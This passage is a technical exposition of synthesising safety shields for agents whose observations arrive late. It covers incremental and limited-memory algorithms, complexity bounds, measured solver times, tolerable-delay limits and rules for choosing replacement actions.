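|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

The shield can look up the smallest predicted gap, g + P − d, in the original delay-free table, so it does not need a separate table for each sum.

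No such compression works for every game. Chen and colleagues point out that nesting copies of their three-position game produces games in which the agent needs memory that grows exponentially with the delay. Any reduction of these games to ordinary games must therefore grow exponentially too.

Fränzle and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can win under a given delay is PSPACE-hard if the delay is written in binary, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Their only upper bound on the running time comes from building the delay into the game graph. The bound is doubly exponential because a binary number with k digits can describe a delay of almost 2ᵏ. They leave open whether a better method exists.

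Designers can limit the growth by storing fewer actions. Cano Córdoba extends the method to shields that store only the last μ pending actions, where μ is smaller than d. The number of stored queues falls to |A|^μ, but the shield must allow for every possible combination of the actions it doesn't store. In the gap game with two steps of delay, a shield that stores only the latest action must be safe even if the one before it was an advance. If the latest action was a retreat, this shield permits an advance only at readings of 5 or more, although a reading of 3 would be enough if both pending actions were retreats. In the three-position game, a shield without memory has no winning strategy even with one step of delay.

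Running time can grow even faster than the graph. For the 4-by-5 room, Chen and colleagues solved the game without delay in 0.18 seconds. After they added the queue, their simple solver took 34 seconds for one step of delay and 51 minutes for two, although each step made the graph only about nine times larger. They therefore developed an algorithm that increases the delay gradually and discards lost states along the way, so it never has to build the full game.

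## Solving the game one step of delay at a time

The incremental algorithm of Chen and colleagues first solves the game without delay, then increases the delay one step at a time. At each step, it computes the permitted actions for the new delay from those for the previous delay. It stops when it reaches the delay the designer specified, or earlier if the agent can no longer win from the start state.

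An agent that can win under a long delay can also win under a shorter one by buffering observations that arrive early. A state that is lost at one delay is therefore lost at every longer delay, so the algorithm can discard it permanently.

### From one delay to the next

A shield for a delay of d steps can use the table of permitted actions for a delay of d − 1 steps. With the extra step of delay, it must judge each action before it receives the next observation, which it needs to look up the answer. It therefore permits an action only if the table permits it for every state that the next observation could show.

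Let ξ_d(s, a₁…a_d) be the set of permitted actions when s is the last observed state and a₁ is the oldest of the d pending actions. In the whole-step form that Cano Córdoba uses, the rule is

ξ_d(s, a₁…a_d) = ⋂ ξ_{d−1}(s′, a₂…a_d),

where s′ runs over every state that can follow when the agent plays a₁ in s and the environment reacts.

In one case from the published solution of the game with a robot and a child, the room has 4 by 4 cells, the robot is in cell (0, 2), and the child is in cell (2, 3), from which it can step left, right or down. Without delay, the robot may stay where it is or move down and then right, whatever the child does. It may also move up and then right to (1, 3), unless the child has just stepped left into that cell. If the robot has not yet seen the child's step, it may use only the first two actions, which are safe in all three cases.

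This method works only if each table contains every safe action. In the three-position game of the previous section, both a and b are safe at c₁ without delay. A designer who kept only a there would get the wrong answer for one step of delay. If the last observed position is c₂ and a is pending, the agent is now at c₁ or c₃. The shortened table permits only a at c₁ and only b at c₃, so no action is permitted at both. The algorithm would then report the whole game as lost, although an agent that remembers its pending action can win it. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the maximally permissive strategy in every round.

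### Removing dead ends

The intersection ensures that the new action is safe wherever it takes effect, but the agent may still have no permitted action one step later, as in the three-position game with two steps of delay. The table for the shorter delay guarantees a next action only to an agent with more recent observations.

Without delay, that game permits both actions at c₁, only a at c₂, and only b at c₃. The table below shows the intersection applied first for one step of delay and then for two.

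| Delay d | Last observed | Pending actions | Next observation | Permitted in each case at delay d − 1 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ | a | c₂ | a | a |
| 1 | c₁ | b | c₃ | b | b |
| 1 | c₂ | a | c₁ or c₃ | a and b; b | b |
| 1 | c₃ | b | c₁ or c₂ | a and b; a | a |
| 2 | c₁ | a, a | c₂ | b | b |
| 2 | c₁ | b, b | c₃ | a | a |
| 2 | c₂ | a, b | c₁ or c₃ | b; a | none |
| 2 | c₃ | b, a | c₁ or c₂ | a; b | none |

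The remaining information states have no permitted action either. With two steps of delay, only two of the twelve information states have a permitted action, and both lead to states where none is permitted. For example, after the opening actions a, a, a shield that used only the intersection would permit b and then have no safe action left to permit.

A procedure called Shrink removes these dead ends. When an information state has just lost its last permitted action, Shrink finds every information state from which the agent could have reached it and deletes the action that leads there. If this leaves another information state without actions, Shrink repeats the process from that one. Shrink uses the same backward search that solves an ordinary safety game, but starts only from newly lost information states.

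In the example, Shrink deletes action b after c₁ when a, a are pending, and deletes action a after c₁ when b, b are pending. This leaves no information state with a permitted action, so no pair of opening actions can work and the algorithm reports a loss.

Chen and colleagues count delay in single moves, so their program handles each step of delay in two halves. Going to an odd δ hides one more environment reaction from the agent, which requires the intersection and Shrink. Going to the next even δ only adds the agent's own preceding action to the queue. This removes no permitted behaviour, so a loss can first appear only at an odd δ. For the three-position game, the program finds winning strategies at δ = 0, 1 and 2 but reports a loss at δ = 3, so the agent can handle one step of delay but not two.

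The paper's Theorem 3 states that the algorithm always terminates. If the agent can win, it returns the maximally permissive winning strategy, and otherwise it correctly reports a loss. The proof is by induction on the delay. The previous table already allowed every play that the new table allows, so those plays are safe. In the other direction, any winning strategy for the longer delay can be converted into one for the shorter delay. Because the previous table is maximally permissive, it already contains the converted strategy, so the intersection cannot discard a winning strategy.

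### Why discarding states helps

In the worst case, the running time is

O(δ · |S₀| · |S₁| · |Σ|^⌈δ/2⌉),

where S₀ contains the states in which the agent moves, S₁ those in which the environment moves, and Σ the agent's actions. The exponent ⌈δ/2⌉ is the delay d in whole steps. Each further step can therefore multiply the work by the number of actions, exactly as in the full reduction. In a game where every sequence of pending actions stays winnable, the algorithm can discard nothing and has to process them all.

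In most games, a smaller share of the actions is safe. If a robot has nine actions but only three of them are permitted at each step, three steps of delay leave 27 sequences of pending actions to consider instead of 729. The full reduction builds all 729 before it looks for unsafe ones, while the incremental algorithm never extends a sequence it has already found to be lost. In nearly all the games that Chen and colleagues measured, this avoided about 99% of the states in the full reduction. The exception was a game with only 14 states, where it avoided 82%. They measured each game at the first delay at which the agent loses, where discarding is most effective.

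### Measured running times

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 processor with 8 GB of memory and stopped each run after one hour of processor time. They compared the incremental algorithm with the full reduction and used the same basic solver for the delay-free game in both. The table gives times in seconds for three sizes of room, with δ measured in single moves.

| Room | Method | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
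|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | full reduction | 0.08 | 11.66 | 11.73 | 1,059.23 |
| 4 × 4 | incremental | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 7 × 7 | full reduction | 7.81 | 2,167.86 | 2,183.01 | over 1 hour |
| 7 × 7 | incremental | 7.71 | 10.67 | 19.04 | 52.47 |
| 7 × 8 | full reduction | 13.07 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 7 × 8 | incremental | 13.44 | 18.25 | 32.69 | 108.60 |

The full reduction takes almost the same time at δ = 1 and δ = 2 because both need a queue of one action, while δ = 3 needs a queue of two.

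The largest difference, 1,059 seconds versus 0.25, comes from a case in which no shield exists, since the robot loses in all these rooms at δ = 3. The incremental algorithm can stop as soon as it finds that the start state is lost. Chen (2021), in *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information*, published the program, DGame, together with its output. DGame runs in Mathematica and takes a game graph, a start state, the unsafe states and a maximum delay. It prints the strategy for each delay and reports whether the game is winning or losing. For a losing game, it also gives the delay at which the strategy no longer exists.

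For the 4-by-4 room at δ = 3, DGame lists only 25 combinations of a state and a pending action before it reports the loss, and none of them has a permitted action. The full reduction has 18,226 states. DGame also merges move sequences that end in the same cell, such as "down, then left" and "left, then down", into one entry.

The times at δ = 2 better show how long it takes to build a shield, because a shield exists there and the algorithm has to complete it. The incremental algorithm was about 53 times faster than the full reduction in the 4-by-4 room and about 115 times faster in the 7-by-7 room.

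A second comparison used a stronger competitor. SafetySynth won the sequential safety track of an annual competition for such solvers from 2016 to 2018. It is a symbolic solver, which means that it represents large sets of states by compact formulas instead of listing them one by one. Chen and colleagues gave it the full reduction in this compact form. They also made the child "stubborn", so that it moves only left or down, which lets the robot cope with longer delays in the larger rooms. The times for the 7-by-7 room, again in seconds, were:

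| δ in single moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetySynth | 1.23 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 24.57 | 23.01 | 2,224.62 |
| Incremental algorithm | 3.60 | 5.52 | 10.08 | 22.75 | 31.18 | 32.98 |

SafetySynth was faster at δ = 0, 1, 2 and 4. The incremental algorithm was slightly faster at δ = 3 and 67 times faster at δ = 5, where the robot can no longer win. In the five smaller rooms, the incremental algorithm was faster at every delay.

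The symbolic solver slows down less as the room grows, however. At δ = 4, going from a 6-by-6 to a 7-by-7 room raised its time from 19.7 to 23.0 seconds, while the incremental algorithm's time rose from 7.5 to 31.2 seconds. The incremental algorithm is therefore most useful when the delay is long and the basic game is fairly small. A symbolic version of it might combine both advantages, and Chen and colleagues planned to build one.

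All the larger games in these tests are variations of a game with one robot and one child. The competition's standard problems would have given more variety, but their file formats make it hard to add a delay. Part of the running time comes from Mathematica. Cano Córdoba rewrote the algorithm in C++ and found it faster on a similar grid game. He made only minor changes to the method and attributes the improvement mainly to the new implementation.

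### Storing fewer pending actions

Discarding lost states does not help much when most sequences of actions are safe. In such games, designers can still limit the work with the shields of Cano Córdoba that store only the newest μ of the d pending actions. Up to a delay of μ steps, the algorithm works as before. For each step beyond that, it uses a different rule:

ξ_d(s, b₁…b_μ) = ⋂ ξ_{d−1}(s′, b₁…b_μ),

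where b₁…b_μ are the stored actions and s′ now runs over every state that can follow s after any action at all. The list of stored actions is the same on both sides because the action that takes effect in s was not on it.

The running time becomes

O(d · |S₀| · |A_env| · |A|^μ),

where |A| is the number of agent actions and |A_env| is the largest number of reactions open to the environment in any state. The exponent now contains the memory instead of the delay, so once the memory is fixed, each further step of delay adds about the same amount of work. In one of the grid games in the thesis, the robot has 25 actions. With three steps of delay there are 15,625 possible sequences of pending actions, but a shield that stores two actions has to distinguish only 625, and a shield that stores one has to distinguish 25.

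The price is a stricter shield. In the gap game, where the shield has to treat each forgotten action as an advance, a forgotten advance costs nothing, but each forgotten retreat raises the smallest reading at which the robot may advance by 2. After three retreats with three steps of delay, this gives:

| Stored actions μ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reading that permits an advance | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

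The rule can be even stricter because it also considers forgotten actions that the shield would have blocked. At a reading of 1 with one step of delay and no memory, it counts the state as lost because it includes the case where the robot advanced and collided. But a robot that always retreats is safe from a gap of 1 under any delay, and it needs no memory. So a simple safe strategy may still exist when the algorithm reports a loss with limited memory.

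The same caution applies to a formula for the least memory a shield needs. Let r be the smallest number of steps in which any choice of actions and reactions could take play from the start state out of the winning region. Cano Córdoba derives the condition

μ ≥ d − r + 1.

At a gap of 1, a single advance can cause a collision, so r is 1 and the formula requires the shield to store all d actions. The example of constant retreat shows that this limit applies to shields computed with his rule, not to every safe strategy. For those shields, r is easy to compute, so a designer can use the formula to rule out values of μ that are too small before solving any delayed game. The experiments in the thesis all use full memory, so they do not measure how much time the limited version saves or how often it interferes with an agent.

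### How hard the problem is in general

The algorithm can establish whether an agent wins under a particular delay, but not that it wins under every delay. In one of the 14-state games, the incremental algorithm found winning strategies up to δ = 30 within the one-hour limit, and the full reduction reached δ = 22. Neither would ever have found a loss, because the environment in this game has only one possible reaction in every state, so the agent can calculate exactly where it is, however old its observations are. When Chen and colleagues gave the environment two extra moves in a single state, the agent lost at δ = 3.

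Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann (2023) proved in *Strategies Resilient to Delay* that deciding whether an agent can win a safety game under every delay is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve the problem with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the game, but the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved in polynomial memory. Computer scientists know no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems and generally believe that none exists.

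The proof translates the question into delay games, which Hosch and Landweber studied in the 1970s. In a delay game, one player has to announce moves in advance, and the opponent sees them before replying. An agent with a delay of d steps corresponds to a player who announces d moves ahead, since both commit to their actions before they see the reactions.

The opponent in a delay game can exploit the announced moves, whereas a real environment has no access to an agent's pending actions. This difference does not affect whether the agent has a guaranteed win, because a winning strategy has to succeed against every sequence of reactions, including the one a fully informed opponent would choose. The difference does matter when players may choose at random. Fränzle and colleagues describe games that an agent wins with probability 1 under delay, although the corresponding player in the delay game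 is certain to lose.

The translation also shows when a search through longer and longer delays can stop. Fränzle and colleagues call a delay decisive if an agent that wins under it also wins under every other delay. Chen and colleagues had conjectured that such a delay could be calculated from the game graph by taking the least common multiple of the lengths of all its cycles and adding the lengths of the longest paths into and out of them. Fränzle and colleagues prove that every safety game has a decisive delay at most exponential in its size, and that some games need one that large. The incremental algorithm could therefore determine whether the agent can win under every delay by running up to the decisive one, but this could take exponentially many rounds, each of which may require more computation than the last, so it is infeasible for all but very small games.

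Other kinds of rules are harder. If the agent has to reach a goal instead of avoiding unsafe states, deciding whether it can win under every delay is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. For rules written in linear temporal logic, a common language for statements such as "every request is eventually answered", the time rises to triply exponential.

All these results assume that play proceeds in discrete moves. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extends the problem to timed games, which model real time directly, and assumes a known delay between scheduling an action and carrying it out.

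## How much delay a task tolerates, and what each step costs

An agent may be able to guarantee safety with one step of delay but not with two. Before engineers pay for faster sensors or accept a stricter shield, they need to know how much delay their task tolerates and how much freedom the agent loses as the delay approaches that limit.

### Why a longer delay never helps

Chen and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that an agent with no winning strategy under some delay has none under any longer delay. The proof uses the same waiting trick as the buffer for early messages. If an agent has a winning strategy for three steps of delay but its observations arrive after only one, it plays the strategy's three opening actions and then holds each observation for two more steps. Any resulting play could also have occurred under the longer delay, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

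A shield designed for the shorter delay usually permits more actions, but one safe strategy is enough for the lemma. The lemma's converse is false, because the agent in the three-position game wins with one step of delay and loses with two.

An agent that can guarantee safety without delay can therefore do so either for every delay up to some maximum or, as Fränzle and colleagues point out, however long the delay.

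### Finding the largest tolerable delay

The largest delay a task tolerates is the largest d for which the agent has a winning strategy from the start state. A designer can find it from the incremental algorithm's output. If the agent wins without delay and the algorithm first reports a loss at δ = k + 1, the agent tolerates k single moves, or k/2 steps. The first loss always occurs at an odd δ, so k/2 is a whole number. If the algorithm reaches the requested delay without a loss, its output shows only that the limit is at least that delay.

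The limits below come from the runs of Chen and colleagues.

| Game | First loss (δ in single moves) | Largest tolerable delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three-position game | 3 | 1 |
| Robot and child, all seven rooms from 4 × 4 to 7 × 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot and stubborn child, four rooms up to 5 × 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot and stubborn child, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 rooms | 5 | 2 |
| 14-state game with one reaction per state | none up to 30 | unlimited |
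| The same game with two extra reactions | 3 | 1 |

A larger room helped the robot only against the stubborn child.

The longest delay at which the agent can still win can also differ between states of the same game. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call this delay the state's controllability value. They find it by solving the game for each delay up to a chosen cutoff. Without a cutoff, the search would never end for a state from which the agent can win at any delay.

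### The cost in distance

Even delays well below the limit make the shield stricter. Suppose the person in the gap game stands still. The shield cannot observe this yet, so it must allow for the person having come 1 closer in each of the last d steps. The smallest predicted gap is then d less than the true gap. The robot may advance only if that predicted gap is at least 3, so the true gap must be at least 3 + d, which is one unit more for each step of delay.

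If the person approaches at every step, the smallest predicted gap is the true one, and the robot may advance at a gap of 3 under any delay. Here delay restricts the robot only when the person does not approach at every step. Since most people do not walk straight at robots, delay would restrict a real robot most of the time.

The calculation also works for other speeds. Let v be the distance the robot advances in a step and w the most that the person can close, and suppose the robot can retreat at least as fast as the person approaches. If the person stands still, the smallest true gap at which the robot may advance is

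1 + v + (d + 1) · w.

Each extra step of delay adds w, the distance the person could cover in that step. The robot's own speed does not affect this amount, because its pending actions are already known.

### The cost in permitted actions

In the escape game with a robot and a child, delay reduces the robot's choice of actions. The game in the 4-by-4 room has 224 states and 738 transitions, and it is the robot's turn in 112 of the states. Chen and colleagues printed the complete strategies for δ = 0 and δ = 1, so the actions the robot loses can be counted.

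| | No delay | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of robot position and last seen child position with a permitted action | 92 of 112 | 66 of 112 |
| Permitted actions in all combinations together | 276 | 142 |
| Average per combination with a permitted action | 3.0 | 2.2 |

One step of delay removes almost half of the permitted actions. This figure comes from the strategy for δ = 1, since going on to δ = 2 removes nothing more. The counts treat all combinations equally, although a robot would meet some far more often than others.

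In one example, the robot is at (1, 1), just below an obstacle, and last saw the child at (2, 3).

| Delay d | Child's moves the robot has not seen | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left-up, left-down, down-left, down-right, right-down, stay |
| 1 | 1 | left-up, stay |
| 2 | 2 | none |

With one unseen move, the child may have stepped down to (2, 2), where only "left-up" and "stay" are safe. With two unseen moves, the robot needs an action that is safe whatever both moves were. If the child first stepped to (2, 2), only "left-up" is safe, but if the child first stepped left to (1, 3), "left-up" is unsafe, so no action is safe in both cases.

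This dead end makes other states unsafe too. If the robot is at (1, 1) and last saw the child at (3, 3), "left-up" and "stay" are both safe for the moment. But the next observation may show the child at (2, 3), and then the robot has no safe action after either one. The algorithm therefore deletes both. The deletions continue back to the start state, so the robot loses at δ = 3, which is two steps of delay.

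Stricter shields also make agents less productive. In a similar grid game by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a treasure-collecting robot scored less with each extra step of delay.

### When neither side can force the outcome

In an ordinary safety game, either the agent or the environment has a winning strategy. With delay, a game can be undetermined, meaning that neither has one. Chen and colleagues give the example of an endless guessing game in which the environment calls heads or tails and the agent must repeat the call in its next move. Without delay, the agent can win by repeating each call. With any positive delay, it has to answer before it hears the call, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer. But the environment cannot guarantee a wrong one, because it does not see the pending answer and the agent might guess right every time.

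If the agent can force a win without delay but not with d steps of delay, then neither side can force the outcome at d steps. The environment does not see the pending actions, so it can force a violation under delay only if it could already force one without delay. The three-position game and the 4-by-4 room are both undetermined in this sense at two steps of delay.

A designer whose solver reports a loss should therefore check the delay-free result. If the agent loses there too, the environment can force a violation however fast the sensors are. If the agent wins there, no shield can rule out a violation at this delay, but the solver's result doesn't indicate how likely one is. In the guessing game, an agent facing random calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten, and it will eventually fail with probability 1. In other games, a violation might require a rare combination of moves.

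An agent that cannot guarantee safety can sometimes still guarantee a probability of staying safe by choosing its actions at random. Fränzle and colleagues describe a safety game in which the environment uses its first move to try to guess whether the agent's second action will be heads or tails. Under delay, the agent must choose that action before it learns the guess. By tossing a coin, it stays safe with probability 1/2, and neither side can guarantee a better chance of winning.

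They also prove that for every rational probability between 0 and 1, there is a game that the agent wins under delay with exactly that probability. For a probability of n/m, each side picks a number from 0 to m − 1, and the agent wins if the sum leaves a remainder below n when divided by m. If the agent picks each number with equal chance, all remainders are equally likely whatever the environment picks. In their version the agent picks first, so the proof must assume that delay also hides the agent's number from the environment. If the environment picks first, the proof needs only the agent's own delay.

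Random choices cannot restore a full guarantee in a safety game, however. Every violation happens after finitely many steps, so if a random strategy allows even one play that reaches an unsafe state, an environment that makes the moves in that play causes a violation with positive probability. A strategy that is safe with probability 1 therefore allows no unsafe play, and the agent could follow it just as safely without the random choices. Fränzle and colleagues show that coin tossing can win with probability 1, but they use games in which the agent has to reach a goal at some point.

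Randomising also depends on keeping the pending actions secret. If the environment could see them, for example by intercepting radio commands, it could respond to each random choice before the action took effect.

### When a task tolerates any delay

The robot in the gap game tolerates any delay because it can retreat forever without looking. Every safety game that tolerates any delay has a similar fixed, infinite sequence of actions that is safe whatever the environment does, though the sequence may be more complicated than repeating one action.

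An agent can win under every delay exactly when it has an infinite sequence of actions that is safe however the environment reacts. An agent with such a sequence can follow it under any delay. Conversely, under a delay of d steps, the first d + 1 actions cannot depend on the environment, so an agent that wins has d + 1 actions that are safe against every sequence of reactions. An agent that wins under every delay therefore has safe sequences of every length. Because it has only finitely many actions to choose from, there must be an infinite sequence whose finite beginnings are all safe.

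Klein and Zimmermann (2014) prove the matching result for delay games in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*. The controller in those games usually has the advantage of seeing the opponent's moves in advance, so Lemma 3.3 of Fränzle and colleagues gives the agent under delay the opponent's role. The agent must avoid unsafe states, so the controller's goal in the delay game is to reach them. The bounds for delay games with a goal to reach therefore apply to safety games under delay.

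One of these bounds limits how much delay a designer has to test. During a blind plan, the agent can track the set of states it might be in. If it moves among n states, there are at most 2ⁿ such sets. A longer blind plan must produce the same set twice, and the agent can then repeat the actions between the two occurrences forever. So if it wins under a delay of 2ⁿ steps, it wins under every delay. Theorem 4.4 of Fränzle and colleagues gives a bound of the same form, with a decisive delay of 2 · 2^|G| single moves, or 2^|G| steps, where |G| is the number of states plus the number of actions plus the size of the automaton that describes the safety rule.

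For most games this bound is far too high to be useful. In the 4-by-4 room, n is 112 and 2ⁿ is about 5 × 10³³, while the actual limit is one step. But no much smaller bound can hold for all games, as an example by Klein and Zimmermann shows. In terms of an agent and its environment, it works like this:

1. The agent's actions are the numbers from 1 to n. Its first action has no effect.
2. The environment then names one of the numbers, j.
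3. From its second action on, the agent loses if it plays j twice with no larger number in between.

Without delay, the agent hears j and plays some other number forever. With d steps of delay, it must choose d relevant actions before it hears j, so those actions must be safe for every possible j. For n = 3, the longest safe sequence is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. It has seven numbers, and any eighth would complete a forbidden pair.

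In general, the longest sequence has 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. It consists of the longest sequence for n − 1, then n, then the shorter sequence again. The agent therefore tolerates exactly 2ⁿ − 1 steps of delay, although it moves in only 2n + 1 safe states. For n = 10, it tolerates 1,023 steps with 21 such states. Fränzle and colleagues use this family of games for their Theorem 4.5, which gives a limit of 2ⁿ single moves. Counting directly gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 single moves, nearly twice as many, but the growth is exponential either way.

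The same game is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' conjectured cycle-length formula. Fränzle and colleagues claim to prove the conjecture, but their theorem shows only that some exponential decisive delay exists. In the number game, every cycle has two or four single moves, so the formula puts the decisive delay at 10 or less, however large n is. With n = 3, the agent wins at δ = 10 and δ = 14 but loses at δ = 15. A designer who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that this agent tolerates any delay.

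Finding the exact limit also takes a lot of computation in theory. The limit is one less than the minimum number of moves the controller must see in advance to win the corresponding delay game. *Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games* (2020) gives an exponential-time algorithm that approximates this minimum for a broad class of rules that includes safety. The straightforward exact method takes doubly exponential time.

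### When the required delay is too long

If the real delay exceeds the limit, or leaves the agent too little freedom, engineers can change the system, the model or the guarantee.

Faster sensing, computing or communication helps only if the agent can win the game without delay and the worst-case latency falls enough to reduce d by at least one whole step. Lowering only the average latency does not change the game.

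Slower motion reduces v in the gap formula, which shortens the required gap once but doesn't reduce the distance added by each step of delay, because that depends on the person's speed. Relying on slower motion also assumes that a slow agent is a safe one. This is often true of a car approaching a crossing, because a slower car can stop in a shorter distance. The assumption is doubtful for the robot in the escape game, which can move two cells while the child moves one and needs that advantage to get away.

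With a tighter environment model, the shield has fewer reactions to allow for. In the gap game, lowering the person's maximum speed reduces w, so each step of delay has less effect. In the two largest rooms with a stubborn child, restricting the child's moves raised the tolerable delay from one step to two. But the restriction must be true. A designer who overlooked the two extra reactions in the 14-state game would conclude that the agent tolerates unlimited delay, when it tolerates only one step.

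Designers can weaken the guarantee in two ways. They can remove states from the unsafe set, for example by allowing contact at very low speed if they are sure it does no serious harm. Or they can accept a small probability of violation, which requires reliable statistics about the delays or the environment.

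## Choosing the replacement for an unsafe action

When a post-shield blocks an action, it has to send a safe one instead, and often several are available. All of them preserve the guarantee, but they differ in how soon the shield has to intervene again.

For example, suppose the robot in the gap game can also stand still, and there is no delay. The gap starts at 2, the person does not move, and the agent tries to advance at every step. Advancing from 2 is unsafe, but standing still and retreating are both safe. If the shield makes the robot stand still, the gap stays at 2 and the shield has to block the next advance too. If it makes the robot retreat, the gap grows to 3 and the agent can advance once before the shield has to act again. Over 100 steps, the shield intervenes 100 times if it makes the robot stand still and 50 times if it makes it retreat.

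### Minimal interference under delay

These two replacement rules interfere equally little under the definition in Cano Córdoba's thesis. He defines the interference set of a post-shield and an agent as all situations in which the agent might choose an action that the shield would change. For a pre-shield, the set contains the situations in which the unshielded agent might choose an action missing from the shield's list. A shield interferes minimally if it guarantees safety and, for every agent, its interference set lies inside that of every other shield that guarantees safety.

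Under delay, this comparison is fair only between shields with the same information. Theorem 3.3 of the thesis therefore covers agents and shields whose decisions depend only on the newest available observation, which is d steps old, and the last μ actions. Among these shields, the pre-shield that lists the actions of the maximally permissive strategy interferes minimally. A post-shield based on the same strategy also interferes minimally, no matter which winning strategy supplies its replacement actions.

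The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another safe shield allows an action that this shield blocks. Some agent in the class chooses that action, and the other shield keeps that agent safe, so the action belongs to a winning strategy. But the maximally permissive strategy permits every such action, so it could not have blocked this action. If μ is smaller than d, the theorem assumes that a maximally permissive strategy exists.

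Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, apply the same standard to rules that limit speed or acceleration.

The theorem determines when a shield should intervene, but not which action it should substitute. It compares the situations in which shields intervene without accounting for how often an agent reaches them, and it gives all interventions equal weight. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) instead assigns a penalty to each intervention, in the simplest case 1 for every changed command. The shield then minimises a weighted long-run average of this penalty and a penalty for poor performance, which requires a probabilistic model of the environment.

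### Replacement rules without delay

To hand control back quickly, some earlier shields, called k-stabilizing shields, may deviate from the agent's commands for at most k steps in a row after an error. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, show that this limit can be impossible to guarantee for a drone that follows an operator's plan. When the drone has to leave a restricted zone, the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint, but the planner continues as though the drone had stayed. Its next command may be impossible from the drone's real position, so the shield has to replace that one too, and this can go on forever. Admissible shields guarantee a recovery time where possible. Otherwise, they choose the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the operator's later commands help.

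Könighofer and colleagues suggest simpler rules, such as choosing a safe action similar to the blocked one, or the next best action if the agent ranks its options.

A cruise-control test in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) shows how much the rule can matter.

| Replacement rule | Cost (lower is better) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
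| Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The rule designed to minimise cost led to about 50% more interventions than the rule designed to minimise interventions, while their costs differed by less than 10%. A designer therefore has to decide whether to favour fewer interventions or lower cost.

### Two scores for delayed shields

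Cano Córdoba and colleagues proposed two rules for delayed shields, both meant to reduce later interventions. Each rule scores every state, and the shield picks the permitted action that leads to the highest expected score.

The robustness value of a state is the length of the shortest path from it to an unsafe state. A breadth-first search backwards from the unsafe states computes this value for every state, in time proportional to the size of the game graph. The thesis counts the path in whole steps and ends it at the first state outside the winning region. The path may include foolish actions by the agent, so a state can have a low value even when the agent could easily avoid the danger.

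The controllability value of a state is the largest delay it tolerates. A state tolerates a delay if at least one list of pending actions still leaves the agent a permitted action. A state that is lost even without delay gets −1. Computing this value takes more work than computing robustness, because it requires solving the delayed game up to the chosen cutoff, and each extra step of delay can multiply the work by |A|, the number of agent actions. Cano Córdoba argues that it is useful when the real delay varies, because an agent that sometimes receives fresh observations has more freedom in states that tolerate long delays.

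In the gap game, only robustness distinguishes standing still from retreating. From a gap of 2, standing still leaves a gap of 1 or 2, both one step from a collision. Retreating leaves a gap of 2 or 3, which are one and two steps from a collision. The shield retreats because that averages 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for standing still. Controllability is the same for both actions, because the robot can retreat forever from any gap of 1 or more, whatever the delay.

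### Averaging over the predicted states

When observations are delayed, the shield cannot determine which state a replacement action will lead to. For each permitted action, it therefore finds every state that could result from taking that action in any of the predicted states, allowing for every possible reaction. It then averages the scores of the resulting states and chooses the action with the highest average.

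The 2023 paper averages over the set of possible states. The thesis counts a state once for each path that leads to it, which amounts to assuming all paths are equally likely. For example, if the person in the gap game has made two unseen moves, the state in which they have come closer by a total of 1 counts twice, because they could have done so in either move.

Cano Córdoba's example uses the grid game in which the environment can push the robot one cell after each move and the cells (4, 4) and (6, 7) are forbidden. The delay is one step, the last observed cell is (3, 4), and "up" is pending. Only "up" and "left" are safe as the next action. He finds that "left" has a slightly higher average controllability. For robustness he selects "up", but he compares it with "right", which the shield forbids here. Over all 25 combinations of two pushes, the average robustness is 1.8 steps for "left"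 and 1.64 for "up", so "left" is also the better choice for robustness.

A designer could also rank actions by their worst predicted state. In the grid example the two actions tie, since either could leave the robot one step from a forbidden cell. In other cases the two methods rank actions differently. Suppose a warehouse robot receives observations one step late. A cart has just turned into either the robot's aisle or the next one, and the robot cannot yet see which. The shield has stopped the robot from advancing and can make it wait or turn into a cross-aisle, where the nearest danger is the edge of a loading dock. The table gives the robustness values in steps.

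| Replacement | Cart in the robot's aisle | Cart in the next aisle | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Turn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Waiting has the higher average value, but turning has the better worst case. Neither choice endangers the robot, because the shield ranks only actions that are safe for both positions of the cart. Averaging suits the aim of fewer interventions in typical operation, provided that the counts reflect how often each outcome occurs. If the cart enters the robot's aisle with probability p, the expected value of waiting is 6 − 5p, which is above 3 only when p is less than 0.6. The counts also depend on how the designer writes the model. If the designer lists a slow and a fast turn into the next aisle as separate reactions, that outcome counts twice and the average for waiting rises. Cano Córdoba notes that better probabilities could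 replace the equal weights, but leaves this for future work.

Averaging has its own cost. For each last observed state, the computation may have to go through

(|A_env| · |A|)ᵈ

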